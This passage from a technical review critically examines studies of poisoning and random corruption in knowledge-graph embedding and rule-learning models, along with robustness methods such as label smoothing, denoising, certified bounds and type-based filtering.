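The table applies this to the sound and bad rules above, and to a newly invented rule that has 100 cases and no support until the attacker adds 30 of its conclusions:

| Rule and edits | Successes / cases | Counted confidence | Idealised NCRL confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound rule, before | 45/50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Sound rule, after 20 deletions | 25/50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
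| Bad rule, before | 40/100 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Bad rule, after 30 additions | 70/100 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Invented rule, before | 0/100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Invented rule, after 30 additions | 30/100 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

By this calculation, deleting conclusions barely weakens a sound rule, while a modest number of false facts makes an invented rule look strong. NCRL's results on WN18RR follow this pattern, with no loss after chosen deletions and a 28% loss after chosen additions. Path sampling is therefore another possible reason for that contrast, alongside the treatment of tied answers. However, path sampling doesn't explain why random deletions raised NCRL's score. The calculation also assumes that each path's proportions can be fitted separately, which NCRL can't do because it uses one network for all paths.

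Requiring probabilities to add up to 1 can also make a rule's confidence depend on facts that would have no effect on it under counting. On YAGO3-10, NCRL learned two rules with the same conditions. If X is known for Z and Z is affiliated to Y, one rule concludes that X is affiliated to Y and the other that X plays for Y. The two conclusions share the probability, so false "plays for" facts that fit these conditions could lower the confidence of the affiliation rule.

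### How the additions changed NCRL's rules

Zhao and colleagues collected the 50 most confident rules that NCRL learned for each of several relations, before and after their additions. They compared the distribution of these rules' confidences with NCRL's Hits@10 on the same relation. For the profession relation in FB15k-237, they report that the additions disrupted the valid rules and Hits@10 fell dramatically. Hits@10 also fell for the region relation in FB15k-237 and for hypernym in WN18RR, where they suggest that NCRL had learned many bad rules with high confidence.

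The suggestion about region and hypernym fits the invented rule in the table. The profession result needs a different explanation, because adding facts doesn't remove any cases where a valid rule succeeds. False facts could satisfy the conditions of valid rules in more cases where the rules' conclusions are wrong. False facts with other relations could also take some of the probability NCRL had given to profession. The distributions don't show which explanation is correct.

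The analysis also doesn't identify the bad rules. Zhao and colleagues made the false facts from a list of altered rules, so they could have checked whether those rules were among NCRL's top 50 after the attack. Without that check, we can't rule out that the new high-confidence rules came from somewhere else. The analysis covers only additions, so it doesn't test the prediction that deleting conclusions hardly lowers NCRL's confidences. Repeating the comparison on a graph with deletions would test it directly.

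## Random corruption, and training methods meant to resist it

Knowledge graphs in practical use contain many false facts that were added by accident. Faralli, Lenzi and Velardi (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Knowledge Graphs Enrichment and Pruning Methods*, cite an accuracy of 95% for YAGO and about 55% for an early release of NELL, a graph that software builds by reading web pages. Accidental errors don't reinforce each other as deliberately chosen edits can, so attack studies use random edits as a baseline. But a model trained on a graph like NELL has to handle many accidental errors, and several groups have measured how well models do this or proposed training methods to help.

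### Corruption that changes with every batch

Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues tested five embedding models in *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks* (2024), published in 2025 as *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks*. Four of the models, DistMult, ComplEx, QMult and Keci, multiply embeddings in different number systems, while the fifth, MuRE, measures distances between embeddings. They used WN18RR, FB15k-237, NELL-995-h100 (a subset of NELL) and two small graphs, UMLS and Kinship, and trained every model five times with different random seeds.

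These models learned from label vectors. For a head and relation such as (Einstein, bornIn), the label vector has a 1 for each recorded tail, here Ulm, and a 0 for every other entity. Training works through such examples in batches, and one pass through all of them is an epoch. Kapoor and colleagues corrupted between 1% and 64% of the examples in three ways:

- **Graph:** they replaced the head or the relation and kept the labels, so that Laplace, for example, was born in Ulm.
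- **Labels:** they turned every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0.
- **Parameters:** they added random numbers to the vector of the head or the relation.

In the attacks described earlier, the edited graph stays the same throughout training. Kapoor and colleagues instead corrupted a new random sample in each batch. Over 100 epochs at 8% corruption, a model trains on each example intact about 92 times and on about eight corrupted versions of it, nearly all different. If someone replaced 8% of the facts before training, the model would train on each false fact 100 times and never on the fact it replaced. Corruption within batches should therefore be easier to withstand, and only someone with access to the training process could carry it out.

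The models withstood a good deal of graph corruption. On four of the five graphs, nearly all the models clearly lost accuracy at 32% and 64% corruption. On FB15k-237, MuRE and Keci were already losing accuracy at 8%. On NELL-995-h100, corruption had little or no effect.

### What one inverted label vector does

Inverting labels did far more damage, but the percentages understate how much it changed the data. WN18RR has 40,943 entities and only 86,835 training facts. Inverting a label vector with a single 1 removes one true fact and adds 40,942 false ones, so nearly a third of the resulting facts are false. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that inverting 0.1% of the vectors would add 3.5 million false facts, about 40 times the number of true facts in the graph.

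On the three larger graphs, every model's MRR fell close to zero. Kapoor and colleagues say that 0.1% corruption was enough to cause this, although the lowest level they list is 1%. The models lost accuracy more gradually on UMLS. It has only 135 entities, so inverting one vector adds at most 134 false facts to 5,216 true ones.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to corrupted labels, less sensitive to corrupted parameters, and least sensitive to corruption of the graph. But this ranking mostly reflects the units used, because corrupting one per cent means something different in each case. A corrupted graph example usually contains a handful of false facts, while an inverted label vector contains tens of thousands. The harm from corrupting parameters depends on how far each vector moves as well as on how many vectors move. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that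 label-flipping attacks from other areas of machine learning can't simply be carried over to knowledge graphs.

### When a little corruption helps

Light graph corruption sometimes improved accuracy. It raised DistMult's MRR on UMLS and, on NELL-995-h100, the MRR of every model except MuRE, with similar gains on the validation facts. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the corruption worked as a regulariser, discouraging models from memorising their training data at the expense of more general patterns.

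This is plausible for corruption that changes with every batch, because no example is sure to appear intact and each false version disappears before the model can memorise it. But Kapoor and colleagues used the same learning rate and 100 epochs for every model and graph, so some models may already have been memorising too much. Comparing the gains with those from an ordinary regulariser, or from stopping training earlier, would show whether the noise does more than make up for poor settings.

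False facts that stay in the graph are a harder case because a model has time to memorise them. Even so, Zhao and colleagues found that random additions slightly raised DistMult's Hits@10 on FB15k-237, and Faralli and colleagues found the same.

### Ten models on graphs with fixed errors

Faralli and colleagues added false facts once, before training, in amounts equal to 10%, 20% or 30% of the number of original facts. They chose the head, relation and tail at random, so most of these facts are less plausible than Zhao and colleagues' random additions, which kept two parts of a true fact. They used three graphs, WN18RR, FB15k-237 and CoDEx Small, the last of which is a sample of Wikidata with 2,034 entities.

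Of the ten models, TransE, TransH, RotatE, BoxE and PairRE are translational in Faralli and colleagues' classification, and DistMult, ComplEx and HolE are semantic-matching models. They put ConvE in a separate group with AutoSF, which searches automatically for a scoring formula that suits the graph. The table gives Hits@10 in per cent, from the study's *Supplementary Materials*:

| Model | CoDEx Small: clean | 30% false | WN18RR: clean | 30% false | FB15k-237: clean | 30% false |
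|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 50.6 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 36.1 | 34.4 | 30.6 |
| TransH | 41.6 | 31.9 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 45.0 | 27.4 |
| RotatE | 56.1 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 47.8 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| BoxE | 39.1 | 37.7 | 50.4 | 45.5 | 44.4 | 39.8 |
| PairRE | 43.0 | 28.9 | 43.4 | 40.1 | 42.9 | 32.4 |
| DistMult | 38.7 | 38.9 | 27.0 | 0.7 | 32.1 | 31.6 |
| ComplEx | 43.3 | 22.2 | 36.9 | 33.0 | 30.0 | 14.2 |
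| HolE | 43.5 | 29.7 | 42.8 | 40.0 | 32.2 | 16.9 |
| ConvE | 28.6 | 16.4 | 43.9 | 37.8 | – | – |
| AutoSF | 42.0 | 31.7 | 40.3 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 33.5 |

(ConvE has no scores for FB15k-237 because Faralli and colleagues found no settings with which it trained successfully.)

DistMult's results are the most extreme. It lost almost nothing on CoDEx Small and FB15k-237, and with 10% false facts its score on FB15k-237 rose to 33.3. Its score collapsed on WN18RR, possibly because of a failed training run. HolE had a similar drop on WN18RR, where its score fell to 12.9 with 20% false facts but was back at 40.0 with 30%, and adding more false facts is unlikely to have improved the model. The study gives only one score per combination, so its results don't separate the effect of false facts from variation between seeds.

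The researchers also put false facts into the test sets, which could have lowered the scores by itself. With 30% noise, 878 of the 3,802 test facts for WN18RR are false, so even a model unaffected by the noise would lose about 23% of its Hits@10 if those facts counted as questions. AutoSF lost only 3%, so the false facts probably weren't counted.

Faralli and colleagues conclude that semantic-matching models resist noise better than translational ones, based on two tasks, judging whether a fact is true and picking out false facts. For link prediction, their results slightly favor the translational models. They ranked the models by how much accuracy each lost per added fact, with lower ranks for smaller losses, and the average rank was 4.9 for the translational models and 5.1 for the semantic-matching ones. The semantic-matching models also varied widely, with ranks of 2.9 for DistMult, 6.1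 for HolE and 6.3 for ComplEx.

Faralli and colleagues attribute DistMult's stability to its simple relations. DistMult is equivalent to a model in which each relation is a diagonal matrix, with zeros everywhere off the diagonal, and they argue that such sparse matrices filter out irrelevant information. They describe DistMult as the only semantic-matching model of this kind. But ComplEx also has a diagonal matrix for each relation, with complex numbers on the diagonal, and it lost about half of its Hits@10 on both CoDEx Small and FB15k-237, so sparsity alone can't explain DistMult's stability.

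Training may matter more. In Faralli and colleagues' tests on FB15k-237, ComplEx fell from 30.0 to 19.4 with 10% false facts, but its score rose slightly when Zhao and colleagues added the same proportion at random. Faralli and colleagues tried only 25 combinations of settings for each model and graph, and even before they added noise, their DistMult and ComplEx models scored well below Zhao and colleagues' versions. A poorly tuned model may react to noise quite differently from a well-tuned one with the same formula.

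### RelatE against TransE and RotatE

*Is Architectural Complexity Overrated?* (Chakraborty, Dahal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model called RelatE and compares it with TransE and RotatE. TransE shifts the head's vector, while RotatE turns it through a set of angles. RelatE gives each entity a set of angles and a separate set of sizes, and scores a fact by how well both match.

The training graph was damaged in five ways: adding random facts, deleting true ones, reversing relations, replacing one relation with another, and adding false facts with plausible types. On average, Hits@10 fell by 19.1% for RelatE, 24.0% for RotatE and 32.8% for TransE. Adding random facts reduced TransE's MRR by 61%, and replacing relations reduced it by 75%.

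The researchers were testing their own model, so the details of the comparison matter, and some are missing. The paper does not state how many edits they made, so the 61% can't be compared with other studies' results for TransE. It reports that RelatE lost 0.071, or 21%, after deletions, but calls the metric Hits@10 in one place and MRR in another. MRR is probably right, since RelatE's clean MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.339, and 0.071 is 21% of that. The researchers used the best publicly available settings for TransE and RotatE, which is reasonable, but those settings were chosen for clean graphs.

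Faralli and colleagues' results only partly support the order of the two older models. RotatE lost a smaller share of its Hits@10 than TransE did on CoDEx Small and WN18RR, but on FB15k-237 it lost 22% and TransE lost 11%.

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the edits distort the sizes while the angles still encode each entity's type. Their evidence is two-dimensional plots of the vectors, in which the angles still form clusters by type after the edits. They don't report testing the model with either part removed, which would be better evidence. The scoring formula may be another reason for the robustness. RelatE penalises a mismatch of δ between angles by |sin(δ/2)|, whose slope shrinks from 0.5 for a tiny mismatch to 0.35 at 90 degrees and zero at 180. A false fact that fits very badly therefore hardly changes the angles during training. RotatE's distance between two points on a circle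 has the same shape, so this could help explain why both models did better than TransE, but not why RelatE did better than RotatE.

### Training with softer labels

With ordinary labels, a model is trained towards complete certainty about every recorded fact, including the false ones. Soft labels set a less extreme target. Label smoothing, for example, replaces 1 with a number such as 0.95 and 0 with one such as 0.05.

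The effect is easiest to see in the slope of the usual loss, binary cross-entropy. If the model gives a fact the probability *p* and the label is *y*, the slope with respect to the fact's score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = p - y$$

Suppose the graph contains the false fact (Emil, bornIn, Turin) and the model gives it a probability of 0.3. An ordinary label raises the score with a strength of 0.7, and a smoothed label with only slightly less, 0.65. Once the probability reaches 0.95, the smoothed label stops raising the score, while the ordinary label continues to. Smoothing therefore does little to stop the model from learning a false fact early in training. It mainly stops the model from distorting its vectors late in training to fit every fact perfectly, and it does this for true and false facts alike.

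Label relaxation, a variant of label smoothing, accepts a range of predictions instead of one exact target. If the model gives the recorded answer enough probability, it can divide the rest unevenly, so a plausible alternative can get more than an absurd one.

Memariani, Röder and colleagues (2025), in *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks*, tested whether soft labels always help. They compared ordinary labels with seven soft-label methods on Kapoor and colleagues' five models and RotatE, using the same five graphs and random noise of up to 64%. Some methods kept the amount of smoothing fixed, while others either searched for the best amount, with 50 runs for each model and graph, or adjusted it during training, raising it when the model seemed to be growing overconfident.

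Across 8,760 experiments, soft labels produced statistically significant improvements in 41 of 48 groups. The paper describes the groups as eight noise levels across five graphs, which would make 40. Eight noise levels and six models would make 48, so each group probably covers one model at one noise level.

The count of 41 out of 48 groups is somewhat inflated if a group qualifies whenever any of the seven methods beats ordinary labels. With seven independent tests at the 5% level, about 30% of groups, or roughly 14 of the 48, would qualify by chance. The benefit is real because 41 is far more than that, but someone who has to pick one method in advance would probably benefit less often. Memariani and colleagues recommend adjusting the smoothing during training, which did better than the search and needed less computation.

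These tests used random noise, and Memariani and colleagues list more structured errors as future work. An attacker could probably adapt. Smoothing reduces the influence of every recorded fact by about the same amount, so false facts that support one another keep their advantage over random ones. Attackers who choose edits from rules don't need to know the loss function, and those who use the model's gradients could compute them with the smoothed labels.

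### Denoising during training

Another approach trains the model to tolerate shifts in its vectors. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, add random noise to entity vectors during training and make the model estimate the noise it received. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{n}-\hat{\mathbf{n}}\rVert^2$$

where **n** is the added noise, **n̂** is the model's estimate and λ sets the weight of the second task.

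The noise estimate comes from the slope of the score. For example, a one-dimensional model might penalise a fact by ½(*h* + *r* − *t*)². With the head at 1, the relation at 2 and the tail at 3, the penalty is zero. If noise moves the head to 1.4, the slope of the penalty there is 1.4 + 2 − 3 = 0.4, which equals the noise. Training favours models whose slopes indicate the shift in this way, so that a displaced vector can be moved smoothly back to the right place.

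Song and colleagues applied the method to two models on FB15k-237, then added random noise to the trained entity vectors and measured the MRR. At the higher of two noise levels, denoising raised the MRR of TuckER, a semantic-matching model, from 0.141 to 0.286. It raised the MRR of HousE, which rotates and reflects vectors, from 0.210 to 0.263. HousE was so stable that they had to use noise 30 to 50 times larger than for TuckER to see a difference. Without noise at test time, the gain was only about 0.4%.

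### What the certified bound covers

Song and colleagues also calculate a certified radius, a distance within which no shift, in any direction, should change the answer. They adapt randomised smoothing, a technique from image recognition. For each test question, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the vectors 1,000 times and count how often the model still gives the correct answer. From the count they calculate a lower limit *p* on the true success rate, with 99.9% confidence. If *p* is above one half, the radius is

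$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. A success rate of at least 0.60 gives a radius of 0.25σ, and one of at least 0.84 gives about 1σ. Even 1,000 successes out of 1,000 give only about 2.5σ, because a finite number of trials can't rule out rare failures.

Denoising produced large gains in MRR under noise but made almost no difference by this measure. TuckER's average radius went from 0.520σ to 0.526σ, and the share of test facts with any guarantee stayed at 25.3%. HousE's average radius went from 0.572σ to 0.578σ.

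The guarantee also applies to a smoothed model, which answers each question many times with fresh noise and takes a vote, rather than to the original model that people would normally use. Song and colleagues argue that the gap between the two models becomes negligible at high confidence, so the original has the same radius. But the 99.9% is confidence in the estimate of *p*, not a measure of that gap. Suppose the original model answers correctly everywhere except in one tiny region next to Emil's vector. Random noise almost never lands there, so *p* is close to 1 and the radius is large. A small shift into that region would still change the original model's answer, although the smoothed model's vote would remain correct.

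### Why a bound on shifts is not a bound on edits

Even a valid certified radius would not establish how many false facts a model can withstand. The radius applies to a trained model whose question vectors move a known distance. An edit changes the training graph, and the formula does not limit how far retraining then moves the vectors.

In the simplified version of TransE, a false fact moves an entity's vector less if the entity has many true facts, so the same certified radius can protect against an edit in one graph but not in another. Suppose Emil's certified radius is 0.5 and a false birthplace implies a position 5 units away. If the graph records four facts about Emil, the edit moves his vector a fifth of the way, a distance of 1, which is twice the radius. If it records 37, the edit moves his vector 1/38 of the way, or 0.13, which is within the radius.

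An attacker's false facts about other people can also move Italy's vector until Italy outranks France as Emil's nationality, while Emil's own vector stays where it was. Conversely, retraining from a new random start can move every vector without changing any answer, so the distance between the old and new vectors may not measure harm at all.

A guarantee against edits would have to state how many edits the model can withstand. One possible design would divide the training facts among 101 separately trained models and combine their predictions by vote. Each edit would affect only one model, so if France won by 70 votes to 31, at least 20 edits would be needed to change the result. A serious drawback is that each model would learn from about 1% of the graph, which on WN18RR is fewer than 900 facts.

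Song and colleagues' 2025 experiments tested shifted vectors, not edited facts. The version published in 2026, also titled *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, lists noisy triples and adversarial manipulation among the causes of such shifts, but its bound still concerns shifts. Attackers could also adapt to the training, because it shifts vectors in random directions. In a space of 100 dimensions, a random shift of length 1 typically moves a vector only about 0.1 in any given direction. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 attack aims for the most harmful direction, so a model that tolerates random shifts may still be vulnerable to it.

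### Filtering facts by entity type

The simplest way to filter out false facts is to use a completion model's own scores, and Faralli and colleagues tested how well this works. They mixed false facts with the true test facts and checked how often a model ranked a false one among the ten least plausible. TransE, trained on the clean graphs, did so for 65% of the false facts on CoDEx Small, 27% on FB15k-237 and 6% on WN18RR, where no other model did better.

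*Type Information-Assisted Self-Supervised Knowledge Graph Denoising* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses entity types to detect noise, which it defines as triples whose types disagree with the majority. This definition assumes that most triples are correct. In one example from NELL, the graph records that Murdoch, classified as a city, controls News Corporation, classified as a person. Cities rarely control anything in this graph, so the combination of types stands out.

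The filter has two parts, both based on R-GCN, which start from entity types instead of individual names. One selects a small set of triples that represents the graph, and the other tries to rebuild the whole graph from that set. The filter flags any recorded triple that the second part fails to rebuild.

The filter flags very few triples, on average 25 on the NELL graph, 49 on WN18RR and 121 on FB15k-237, which has 272,115 training facts. Many of the flags are also wrong. In summarizing one set of results for NELL, Sun and colleagues list ten flagged triples and omit 16 others as not noisy, so at most ten of the 26 were errors. They acknowledge that the filter has trouble telling noise from true facts isolated from the rest of the graph.

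Types are less informative in WN18RR than in FB15k-237. Only 0.05% of the possible combinations of head type, relation and tail type occur in FB15k-237, so an odd combination is easy to spot, whereas 21% occur in WN18RR. The number of flags in WN18RR also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42.

Sun and colleagues corrupted up to 1% of the type labels and found that the filter still flagged about the same number of triples. This is weak evidence of robustness, because they may not be the same triples. The main experiments looked for errors already in the graphs, and an appendix covers abnormal triples the researchers added themselves. Neither kind of error comes from an attacker who knows about the filter.

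Such an attacker could easily avoid the filter by adding false facts with normal types. The filter might catch the absurd additions that CRIAGE and Betz and colleagues' attack produce, but the false fact that Emil was born in Turin would pass, as would most edits that exploit WN18RR's symmetric relations. A large budget also undermines the assumption about the majority. The invented graph of five people has four nationality facts, so adding five false ones that name cities would make cities the normal type for nationality and the true facts the exceptions. Filters of this kind also can't restore facts that an attacker has deleted.

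## Which training facts matter most to a model's accuracy

An attacker who chooses edits by rules or gradients starts from a theory about which facts matter. Two 2026 studies tested this more directly by sorting a graph's training facts by how well a trained model had learned them, editing one part of the sorted list at a time, and retraining the model to measure the loss in accuracy. *When Confidence Turns Against You* (Memariani et al., 2026) sorted the facts by the model's score, while *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma et al., 2026) sorted them by how far each fact scored above the competing answers. In both studies, the facts that a model had learned best were not usually the most damaging to lose.

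### Corrupting one score group at a time

In the score study, Memariani and colleagues assumed an attacker who can ask a model for the score of any fact but can't see its vectors. To simulate those scores, they trained a surrogate model for 100 epochs and used it to score every training fact. They sorted the facts from lowest to highest score and split them into ten equal groups. They picked facts at random from one group and replaced the head, relation or tail of each with a random alternative. They corrupted 2%, 4% or 6% of all training facts this way, which meant up to 60% of the group. As a baseline, they spread the same number of replacements over the whole graph. These false facts stayed in the graph throughout training, unlike the corruption in Kapoor and colleagues' tests, which changed with every batch.

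They trained eight models with six random seeds each. The only model new to this literature is DualE, in which each relation combines a rotation with a shift. (The paper gives a total of 9,792 runs. Eight models, six seeds, five graphs and 34 versions of each graph make 8,160, and the stated total would fit six graphs.)

The table gives the relative drop in MRR, in per cent, at the 6% budget. The first number in each cell is for random replacements, and the second is for the most damaging of the ten groups.

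| Model | Kinship | UMLS | FB15k-237 | NELL-995-h100 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransH | 5.9 / 20.6 | 9.1 / 12.4 | 4.4 / 6.3 | 11.5 / 15.0 | 10.2 / 13.8 |
| DistMult | 8.4 / 13.3 | 14.7 / 16.5 | 8.2 / 12.4 | 2.9 / 11.9 | 12.2 / 13.5 |
| ComplEx | 9.8 / 12.5 | 14.9 / 16.9 | 6.6 / 11.8 | 6.3 / 13.9 | 17.2 / 25.8 |
| DualE | 11.1 / 13.1 | 15.9 / 19.0 | 5.5 / 8.8 | 4.3 / 11.7 | 30.9 / 44.5 |
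| QMult | 10.1 / 14.1 | 15.3 / 18.6 | 5.1 / 7.7 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 11.1 / 13.8 |
| Keci | 11.7 / 13.3 | 13.1 / 16.0 | 9.3 / 11.8 | 7.0 / 13.5 | 7.9 / 13.0 |
| RotatE | 6.5 / 8.5 | 10.1 / 6.3 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 5.2 / 9.0 | 6.9 / 14.6 |
| MuRE | 9.3 / 11.8 | 15.1 / 18.0 | 7.0 / 9.9 | 9.6 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 16.5 |

On the dense graphs, Kinship, UMLS and FB15k-237, which have many facts per entity, corrupting facts with middling to high scores did the most damage, often those in the seventh to ninth groups. The tenth group, with the highest scores, was less often the most damaging. An attacker could therefore ignore more than half of the facts in a dense graph. Results varied more on the sparse graphs, NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR, but the largest drops often came from the lower half of the list.

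DualE had the largest drop, 44.5% on WN18RR, but random replacements alone caused a 30.9% drop. Its results were also erratic. At the 2% budget, random replacements lowered its MRR by 1.3% and the worst group lowered it by 37.7%, more than the worst group did at 4%.

RotatE on UMLS shows the opposite result. Random replacements lowered its accuracy by 10.1%, while corrupting any one of the ten groups lowered it by at most 6.3%. Random replacements come from all ten groups, so one would expect at least one group to do as much harm as the mixture. Perhaps corrupting 60% of one group repeatedly damages the same few patterns, while spreading the edits across groups damages a wider range of patterns.

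### The worst of ten results

Most of the gaps in the table are inflated, because each compares the worst of ten results with a single random one. Even if all ten groups mattered equally, their measured drops would differ by chance, and the largest would usually exceed the baseline. If each measured drop has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the largest of ten equal drops will be overstated by about 1.5 points on average. The median gap in the table is 3.2 points, so this overstatement would account for nearly half of it. A fairer test would use three of the seeds to find the worst group and the other three to measure its drop.

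Memariani and colleagues also compared each group with random replacements, using a paired t-test across the seeds. Ten groups, eight models, five graphs and three budgets make 1,200 tests, and they report no correction for multiple testing. With two-sided tests at the 5% level, about 30 would show a group doing significantly more harm than random replacements by chance alone. But chance would not concentrate the significant results in the upper groups on all three dense graphs, so that pattern is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

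Pezeshkpour and colleagues had earlier found almost no correlation between a fact's score and its effect on a neighbouring prediction. But a correlation detects a steady rise or fall, so it could miss a relationship in which facts with mid-range scores matter most.

Memariani and colleagues did not compare their attack with Zhao and colleagues' rule-based one, whose code they say was not public. It therefore remains unclear whether scores or rules are the better guide to which training facts matter most.

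### Measuring a fact against its competitors

Raw scores are hard to compare across relations. A score of 8 may be outstanding for one relation and ordinary for another. The second study therefore compares each fact only with other answers to the same question. For a fact (*h*, *r*, *t*), the competitors are all the entities that the training graph does not record as tails for *h* and *r*. The separation margin is

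$$\mathrm{Sep}(h,r,t)=\varphi(h,r,t)-b(h,r)$$

where φ is the model's score and *b*(*h*, *r*) is the 99th percentile of the competitors' scores.

Suppose a model scores Lyon and 1,000 other entities as Anna's birthplace. Lyon scores 6.0 and the 99th percentile of the other scores is 4.2, so the margin is 6.0 − 4.2 = 1.8. For Anna's nationality, France scores 8.0 but the 99th percentile of the other scores is 8.5, so the margin is −0.5. The model gives the nationality a higher score than the birthplace, but it separates the birthplace better from the alternatives.

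A margin of zero corresponds to different ranks on different graphs. On WN18RR, one per cent of the competitors is about 409 entities, so a fact just above the boundary could still rank about 400th. On UMLS, one per cent is only one or two entities. The margin corrects for relations whose scores are all high, but not for those whose scores are widely spread, and it covers only questions that hide the tail.

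Memariani and colleagues sorted the training facts by margin and defined five regions. The lowest and highest regions are the ends of the list, each as large as the budget. The three middle regions cover the 20th to 40th, 40th to 60th and 60th to 80th percentiles, and they took facts at even intervals from each. They tested DistMult, ComplEx, Keci, MuRE, TransH and RotatE on seven graphs, with budgets from 2% to 10%. They ran deletions and additions as separate experiments, each with a random baseline.

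### Deleting facts with middling margins

Memariani and colleagues report that the most damaging deletions often came from the middle regions, and that random deletions rarely did the most harm. Their tables give only the largest change among the six strategies. The table below gives the median of those figures across the six models at the 10% budget, in per cent. Density is the average number of facts in which an entity appears, counting training, validation and test facts.

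| Graph | Entities | Density | Largest drop, deletions | Largest drop, additions | Largest gain, additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 14 | 284.57 | 11.0 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Kinship | 104 | 205.50 | 15.2 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| UMLS | 135 | 96.73 | 23.6 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 42.65 | 15.6 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| CoDEx Small | 2,034 | 35.93 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 22,411 | 5.16 | 11.8 | 8.2 | 3.4 |
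| WN18RR | 40,943 | 4.54 | 19.8 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

(The score study prints densities about half as large, because its figures leave out the factor of 2 in its own formula.)

Selecting the largest of six results creates the same problem as selecting the worst of ten. If margins made no difference, the three middle regions would still give the largest result in half of the comparisons, and random deletion would do so in only a sixth. To show that the middle matters, the pattern therefore has to be much stronger than the middle regions "often" giving the largest result and random deletion "rarely" doing so.

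The study also appears to have no repeated runs. Its 5,082 experiments consist of one run for each combination of graph, model, budget, strategy and type of edit, plus one clean run for each of the 42 pairs of graph and model, and the paper mentions no seeds. For most models a new seed changes the MRR only slightly, but *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 12% of the mean for RotatE on WN18RR.

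Some of the results seem very noisy. On FB15k-237, Keci's largest drop from deletions was 23.7% at the 6% budget, 12.3% at 8% and 60.9% at 10%. Removing more facts should not normally do less harm, but in 24 of the 42 pairs of graph and model, the drop shrank at least once as the budget grew. UMLS was the only graph where the drop rose at every step for all six models.

The 60.9% drop probably didn't come from a margin region. Memariani and colleagues repeated the experiment with deletions chosen by other models and again reported a drop of exactly 60.9% for Keci. The two experiments chose different facts, and the only deletions they would naturally share are the random ones. If randomly deleting a tenth of the graph caused the drop, the most likely reason is a failed training run, because none of the seven models Zhao and colleagues tested lost more than 8% of its Hits@10 when the same proportion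 of this graph was deleted at random.

Each pair has only one clean run, so an unusually high or low clean score affects every comparison that uses it. On NELL-995-h100, none of the six ways of deleting 4% of the facts lowered MuRE's MRR. Either MuRE doesn't need the deleted facts, or its clean score was unusually low.

### Choosing edits with other models

Because an attacker may not be able to query the target model, Memariani and colleagues repeated the study with an ensemble of surrogates. DistMult's average margin on FB15k-237 was 7.39 and RotatE's was −1.65, so averaging raw margins would give some models far more influence than others. The researchers instead converted each surrogate's margins to percentile ranks and averaged the ranks. A fact at the 35th, 55th and 60th percentiles in three surrogates averages 50 and goes towards the middle of the list.

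They found broadly the same patterns as before and concluded that margins reflect something common to completion models. The damage was similar in size. At the 10% budget, the largest drop found with the ensemble's scores was bigger than the one found with the target's own scores in 18 of the 42 pairs, smaller in 19 and equal in five. However, the two sets of results would also look alike if it made little difference which facts the attacker deleted.

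WN18RR provides better evidence that the choice of which facts to delete matters. For MuRE, the ensemble's largest drop at every budget was 5.3 to 5.9 percentage points greater than the largest drop from any of six strategies, including random deletion. At the largest budget, the drops were 27.3% and 21.5%. The ensemble therefore found deletions that were clearly more damaging than random ones. Both drops were measured against the same clean run, so an unusual reference score can't explain the gap.

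### When added facts help

To create additions, Memariani and colleagues kept the head and relation of a recorded fact and replaced its tail with one that the training graph did not record. They chose the new tail by its margin. Low-margin tails usually did the most harm because the model then had to learn answers that conflicted with what the rest of the graph implied. Additions did less damage than deletions on every graph in the table.

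Tails with the highest margins often raised the MRR. When the researchers used the target model's own scores, the largest gain was 18.2%, for TransH on Nations. DistMult gained 11.4% on CoDEx Small, but most gains were much smaller. Memariani and colleagues compare the procedure to self-training, in which a model learns from its own confident predictions. They suggest that some of the added facts were true but missing from the graph, which is reasonable, since an unrecorded fact need not be false. For *CoDEx*, Safavi and Koutra (2020) wanted false facts that would be hard for a model to reject, so they collected unrecorded answers that models ranked in the top ten. They had to label these by hand as true or false before using them.

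However, the gains may come from the way the ranking is filtered. Suppose a test question asks which other language Anna speaks, the correct answer is Italian, and the model ranks Spanish first and Italian second. Spanish is the strongest unrecorded answer, so the procedure may add the false fact that Anna speaks Spanish. If the filter then treats Spanish as a recorded answer and removes it, Italian moves up to first place even if the model hasn't changed. *Mind The Margins* does not describe how its filter treated added facts. If the filter used the edited graph, it would exaggerate the gains from strong candidates in particular. It would also exaggerate the drops from deletions, because deleted facts would return to the list of candidates, as in the evaluation code that Betz and colleagues corrected.

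The procedure excluded only facts already in the training graph, so it could also add a test fact to the training data if the model ranked the test answer first. Adding it would be legitimate, because the model predicted the answer without access to the test set, and it would be useful to someone completing a real graph. But the MRR would then partly measure how well the model memorized facts instead of how well it predicts missing ones.

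This possibility matters most on WN18RR, where many test facts are training facts reversed. DistMult gives a fact and its reverse the same score, so the missing reverse of a well-learned fact is an obvious candidate for addition. With the ensemble's additions, DistMult's MRR rose by 8% to 10% and ComplEx's by up to 24.7%. With additions chosen by the target model, DistMult's MRR rose by at most 3.4%, and Keci's and MuRE's did not rise at any budget.

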